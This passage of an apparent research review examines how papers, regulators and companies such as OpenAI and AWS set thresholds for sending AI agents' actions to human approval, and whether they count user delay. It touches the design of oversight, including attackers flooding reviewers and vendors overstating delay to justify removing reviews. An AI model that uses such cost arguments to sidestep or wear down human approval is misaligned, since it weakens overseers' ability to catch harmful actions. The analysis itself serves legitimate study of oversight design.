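Other papers define the cost of review just as narrowly. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' total time by their hourly rate. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) charges a fixed amount for each decision that goes to a person. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) counts the effort of inspecting a draft and giving feedback.

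Even a small cost of waiting can change how many actions are worth reviewing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. Harm per unreviewed action rises with that share because new errors build on uncaught ones. If that harm starts at a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to review about 22% of actions. If waiting made each review a fifth more expensive, the cheapest policy under the same formula would be to review nothing.

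Turan assigns a penalty of 1 point to an unnecessary escalation, for annoyance, and 50 to a missed catastrophe. Leaving milder harms aside, an action is worth escalating if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. If waiting multiplied the penalty for escalation by ten, as in the $500 example, the threshold would be 20%. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio is a choice, and that a smaller one would shift the policy with the lowest total penalty away from escalating almost everything.

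*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) at least mentions delay. It covers software that reads figures from documents, and it recommends review when the chance that a figure is correct is below

1 − (chance it is still wrong after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

Suppose a wrong figure costs $100, a review costs $1, and 1% of figures are still wrong after review. Any figure that is less than 98% certain should then go to a person. If the document also loses $5 of value while it waits, the cutoff falls to 93%. The paper notes that practical versions may need to account for delay in the queue, but its formula has no separate term for that delay.

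Two papers count demands on the user's attention instead of delay. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask and penalizes each one based on how demanding and how justified it is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts the burden of interruptions and questions from the value of an action. Both would count the developer's annoyance at a prompt, but not the two hours her billing software waits for her.

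### Models that price the wait

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes everything the narrower models leave out except the reviewer's mistakes. Its model sends uncertain answers to human experts and adds up penalties for each wrong answer it lets through, each review, and each period a question spends in the queue. The threshold for review therefore changes with the length of the queue.

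Suppose a wrong answer costs $50, a review costs $1, and each waiting question costs $1 per period. In half of all periods, the expert can answer one question, and no more questions will arrive. If the queue is empty, consulting the expert costs $2 on average, so it is worthwhile when the AI is less than 96% likely to be right. If four questions are already waiting, consulting the expert costs $10 on average, and the cutoff falls to 80%.

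Saketos and colleagues also tested a version that learns from the experts' answers how reliable the AI is. In a simulation of 50,000 medical exam questions, they compared this version with a method that ignored the queue. Counting the queue made no difference when experts cleared every question before the next period, but a large difference when questions piled up. The model assumes that experts are always right, so it doesn't account for reviewers who stop reading. Its penalty for waiting is also assumed rather than based on observing users.

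*Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) shows what can happen when a rule for referring decisions ignores delay. In its phone-network experiment, a fast AI model makes routine decisions and can refer some of them to a slower model. When the rule included no penalty for missed deadlines, it referred a few decisions about moving a phone between base stations, and the answers came too late to use. Referrals also slowed the fast model, because both models ran on the same chip. With one referral every 50 seconds, a fifth of the fast model's decisions were late. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but a person's approval of a software release is also useless if it comes after the release.

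Leaving out delay leads to too many prompts. Some models have the opposite gap and include time but not harm. Neither the checkpoint model that Zhou and colleagues tested nor the shared-attention model by Wang, Liu and Wang has a term for damage such as a deleted database. A builder who used either one to place approval gates would drop the prompt for a rare but disastrous command, because asking seldom saves time.

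| Model | What consulting a person costs | Names user delay? | Puts a number on it? | Does it move the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | The person's time and effort | No | No | No |
| *LLM Performance Predictors* | Review time at an hourly rate | No | No | No |
| *The Stochastic Gap* | A fixed amount | No | No | No |
| *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* | Effort to inspect and respond | No | No | No |
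| *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | A fixed amount | No | No | No |
| Turan | Annoyance | No | No | No |
| *Ask Less, Ask Better* | Attention | No | No | No |
| *Proactive Service Agents* | Interruption and questioning | No | No | No |
| *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* | A fixed amount | As a possible addition | No | No |
| Saketos and colleagues | Review and time in the queue | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
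| Bartolucci and Vivo | Reviewer time and delay to other work | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Wang, Liu and Wang | Interruption, answering and delay, but no harm | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Time at the screen, but no harm | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### What official and industry guidance asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. It applies from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for the other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't mention delay. A company could argue that long waits are part of the context of use, but the article doesn't explain how to weigh them against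 risk.

The article's rule on identifying people remotely, for example by their faces, comes closest to accounting for the burden of review. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Delay could count towards that judgment, though the article doesn't specify what would make the requirement disproportionate.

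The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that human oversight can be expensive for companies that deploy agents and can undermine the main reason for using them, which is that they work on their own.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, calls for organisations to document how people oversee a system and to examine its potential costs, including non-monetary ones. Delay could count as one of those costs, but the framework doesn't mention it specifically, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends human approval for high-impact actions. Its guide to agent threats also warns that attackers can overwhelm reviewers with requests. The guide treats this overload as a security problem and doesn't address what users lose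 by waiting.

Singapore's framework recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether oversight still works. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* adds that IMDA, the agency behind the framework, considers continuous review of every workflow impractical at scale. That is a reason to review less, but the checkpoints are still based on potential harm. The framework includes review times to catch careless reviewers, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats logs of reflexive acceptance as grounds to reject a company's claim about how closely people supervise its agent. Neither counts a slow answer as a loss to the person waiting.

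Of these guides, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* comes closest to counting delay. It lists approval systems without time limits as a mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available. AWS advises companies to log when each request is sent and answered, review these records for fatigue or inefficiency, and adjust the thresholds. A company following this advice could find that download requests wait two hours and stop requiring approval for them. AWS doesn't say how long a wait would justify that change, or how to weigh the delay against the risk.

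### What OpenAI and other builders track

OpenAI measures several kinds of friction. For Codex's automated reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues list the escalation rate, approval and rejection rates, added latency, user overrides and the commands it flags most often. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks an action or asks for approval, and where its settings need tuning.

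A company can adjust its review threshold if it finds in its logs that developers keep approving the same harmless command. It can then add that command to a list of those that run without a prompt. OpenAI has such a list for common commands, but it hasn't published the added latency it measures or a rule for how much delay would justify adding a command. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular command runs without a prompt because it is safe enough or because asking about it took too long.

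Friction probably had more influence on who does the reviewing than on where thresholds are set. OpenAI introduced its automated reviewer partly because frequent stops frustrated users and often made long background sessions impossible. The change removed far more waiting than a slightly higher threshold would have, and nobody had to put a value on a minute of delay to make it.

OpenAI explains its choice of threshold more openly for another product, which comments on possible bugs in code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want each comment to be worth more than it costs, which they write as

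chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

They accept that the reviewer will miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using tools that are slow or noisy. Friction therefore affects this threshold, though they call the balance an "opinionated guess" and users can change it. The formula includes the time it takes to check a comment, but has no separate term for how long the code waits. Speed is instead a design target for the reviewer.

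Staffing can also change thresholds in practice. Wang, Liu and Wang describe customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose rules for passing a case to a person can change when few staff are available. This resembles the model by Saketos and colleagues, in which a longer queue means fewer referrals. However, OpenTable may be protecting its staff's time more than its customers'.

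Smaller research designs differ on what counts as delay. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), an approval design for browsing agents, treats the person's decision time as the only delay it adds. In the example of the developer's meeting, it would count only ten seconds of the two hours. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on approvals for robots, notes that most of the delay may come from waiting for supervisors to respond, and recommends measuring that wait separately from computing time.

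| Guidance or practice | Names user delay? | Puts a number on it? | Does it move the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 14 | No | No | No |
| NIST | No | No | No |
| OWASP | No | No | No |
| IMDA | Review time only, as a check on reviewers | No | No |
| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | As a check on reviewers | No | No |
| AWS | Yes, as stalled work | No | It could, after a review of the logs |
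| Trębacz and colleagues, on approvals | Yes | Tracked but not published | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, on its own use of Codex | Counts prompts, not waiting time | No | Possibly, through tuning |
| Trębacz and colleagues, on code review | Yes, as slowness | No | False alarms do, but delay has no term |
| *The Verifiable Action Card* | Decision time only | No | Left to the operator |
| *AuthGuard-R* | Yes | No | No |

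### How payments, paperwork and software changes compare

Since 2019, customers in the EU have usually had to prove their identity in two ways when they pay online, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The EU's technical standards (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) let a payment provider skip this check for a payment that looks low-risk if the provider's overall fraud rate is low enough. The last column below multiplies the size of the payment by the fraud rate.

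| Largest card payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate allowed | Average fraud on a payment of that size |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

In effect, the rules allow average fraud of up to about 15 cents on a payment so that the customer can skip a check. Nobody appears to have derived that figure from the value of customers' time. The law behind the standards called for user-friendly payments, and friction was a reason to have exemptions. But the law based those exemptions on risk, amount, frequency and payment channel, and fraud determined their limits.

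A payment provider whose fraud rate stays above a limit loses the exemption for payments of that size, which may be the more useful lesson for agents. A company could likewise let a class of commands run without approval while measured harm stays low, and bring the prompt back if harm rises. This would be harder than with payments, because banks learn about most fraud from customers, whereas a harmful command may go unnoticed.

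The evidence on lost sales is weaker than the precise limits might suggest. Before the payment rules took effect, 451 Research forecast that they could cost Europe's online economy €57 billion in the first year. Stripe, a payments company that sells software for managing the checks and exemptions, commissioned the forecast. The forecast shows that the industry was taking abandoned purchases into account, but it doesn't show how many customers actually gave up.

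The United States has counted the burden of paperwork for decades. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies must estimate how many hours the public will spend on each form, and the White House budget office must approve the form. Cass Sunstein's *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019) puts the total for 2015 at 9.78 billion hours. These hours cover reading instructions, finding records and filling in the form. They generally don't include the weeks an applicant may wait for a decision, so even this system counts effort much better than delay. The budget office weighs the hours against the usefulness of the information, but it has no fixed number of hours at which it must reject a form.

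Approval of software changes is the closest comparison, because a developer finishes her work and then waits for someone else to allow it. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on surveys of thousands of people in the industry by DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google. It reports that teams needing approval from outside the team took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered from failures more slowly, while their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

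That suggests external approval caused delay without preventing failures, but surveys can't establish this. Companies with fragile systems may be more likely to require approval, and without it their changes might have failed more often than everyone else's. The answers were also self-reported. The surveys still set a useful standard for agents because they report delay and failures together.

### The case for leaving delay out

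One argument is that some harms shouldn't be traded against convenience. If a patient hasn't agreed to share her medical records, saving her doctor ten minutes doesn't justify sharing them. *Proactive Service Agents* builds this into its model, in which interruption and questioning reduce the value of an action, but no amount of value makes up for a missing permission. The agent chooses only among permitted actions, one of which is always to do nothing.

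This is a good argument for keeping permission outside the calculation, but it doesn't determine how many prompts a product needs. The developer has already asked her agent to replace the library, so a prompt about a routine download mostly checks for mistakes. Someone still has to decide which actions need fresh permission, and each addition to that list makes users wait. A firm rule about permission also doesn't require the agent to stop midway, since the patient could agree before it starts.

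Teams may also ignore delay because a few more minutes hardly matter when the alternative is days of human work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams behind deployed agents most often allowed minutes for a response, and that 17% had set no limit. Only 5 of its 20 detailed case studies needed responses in real time. Seven involved human review with relaxed timing, and some agents collected requests to process hourly or overnight.

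In such cases, the right delay weight is close to zero, so including it would barely change the threshold. A builder can only know this by looking at how people use the product. Teams that tolerate minutes of processing may still not tolerate a two-hour wait, or an approval prompt that holds up an overnight run until morning.

A more practical objection is that delay is hard to measure. Long absences dominate the average, and not all waiting time is lost. Counting prompts is easier but can mislead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote their own rules got about 40% fewer prompts than people who approved actions one by one, but their estimated time was only 7% lower, with a plausible range from 27% lower to 19% higher.

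Companies can measure the time directly, however. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. When a person took over a chat that the AI couldn't handle, the chat took longer, but customers gave similar ratings to those for chats handled entirely by people and were no more likely to return with the problem. When customers were already upset, the chats also took longer, but service quality was worse. A company with such data can see where a handover is worth the wait and where it should happen earlier.

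Those who set thresholds may also gain from overstating the cost of delay. A company that sells agents benefits when they run longer without stopping, and a small exaggeration can be enough to justify removing a review. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of causing $500 of damage and the developer catches half of harmful commands. A review then prevents $2.50 of damage on average. If reading the command takes 33 cents of the developer's time and the wait lasts six minutes, the review is worthwhile if an hour of delay costs $20 but not if it costs $25.

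Ignoring delay biases the decision because it treats waiting as costing nothing. That suits a security team that answers for breaches but not for late work. A better safeguard is to publish the hourly cost of delay at which the decision changes, which is about $22 in this case. The developer's employer could then compare that figure with its own costs instead of trusting the vendor's estimate. *Ask Less, Ask Better* does something similar for attention by reporting how much users would have to value their attention to prefer the agent that asks less.

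### How far the claim holds

Eight of the 13 models have no term for delay, and a ninth only suggests adding one. The other four put a value on time, but two of those leave out harm. Only the models by Saketos and colleagues and by Bartolucci and Vivo weigh delay against harm, and both use assumed values. It would be too broad to say that builders routinely leave out friction, because OpenAI tracks it, AWS warns about stalled work, and several models include a penalty for interruptions or demands on attention.

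None of the guidance assigns a value to the time users spend waiting, and OpenAI hasn't published one. Companies may still consider delay when they set thresholds, since their internal rules may differ from what they publish. But a customer who wants to know why her agent stops for one command and not another can't find out whether anyone counted the time she would spend waiting.
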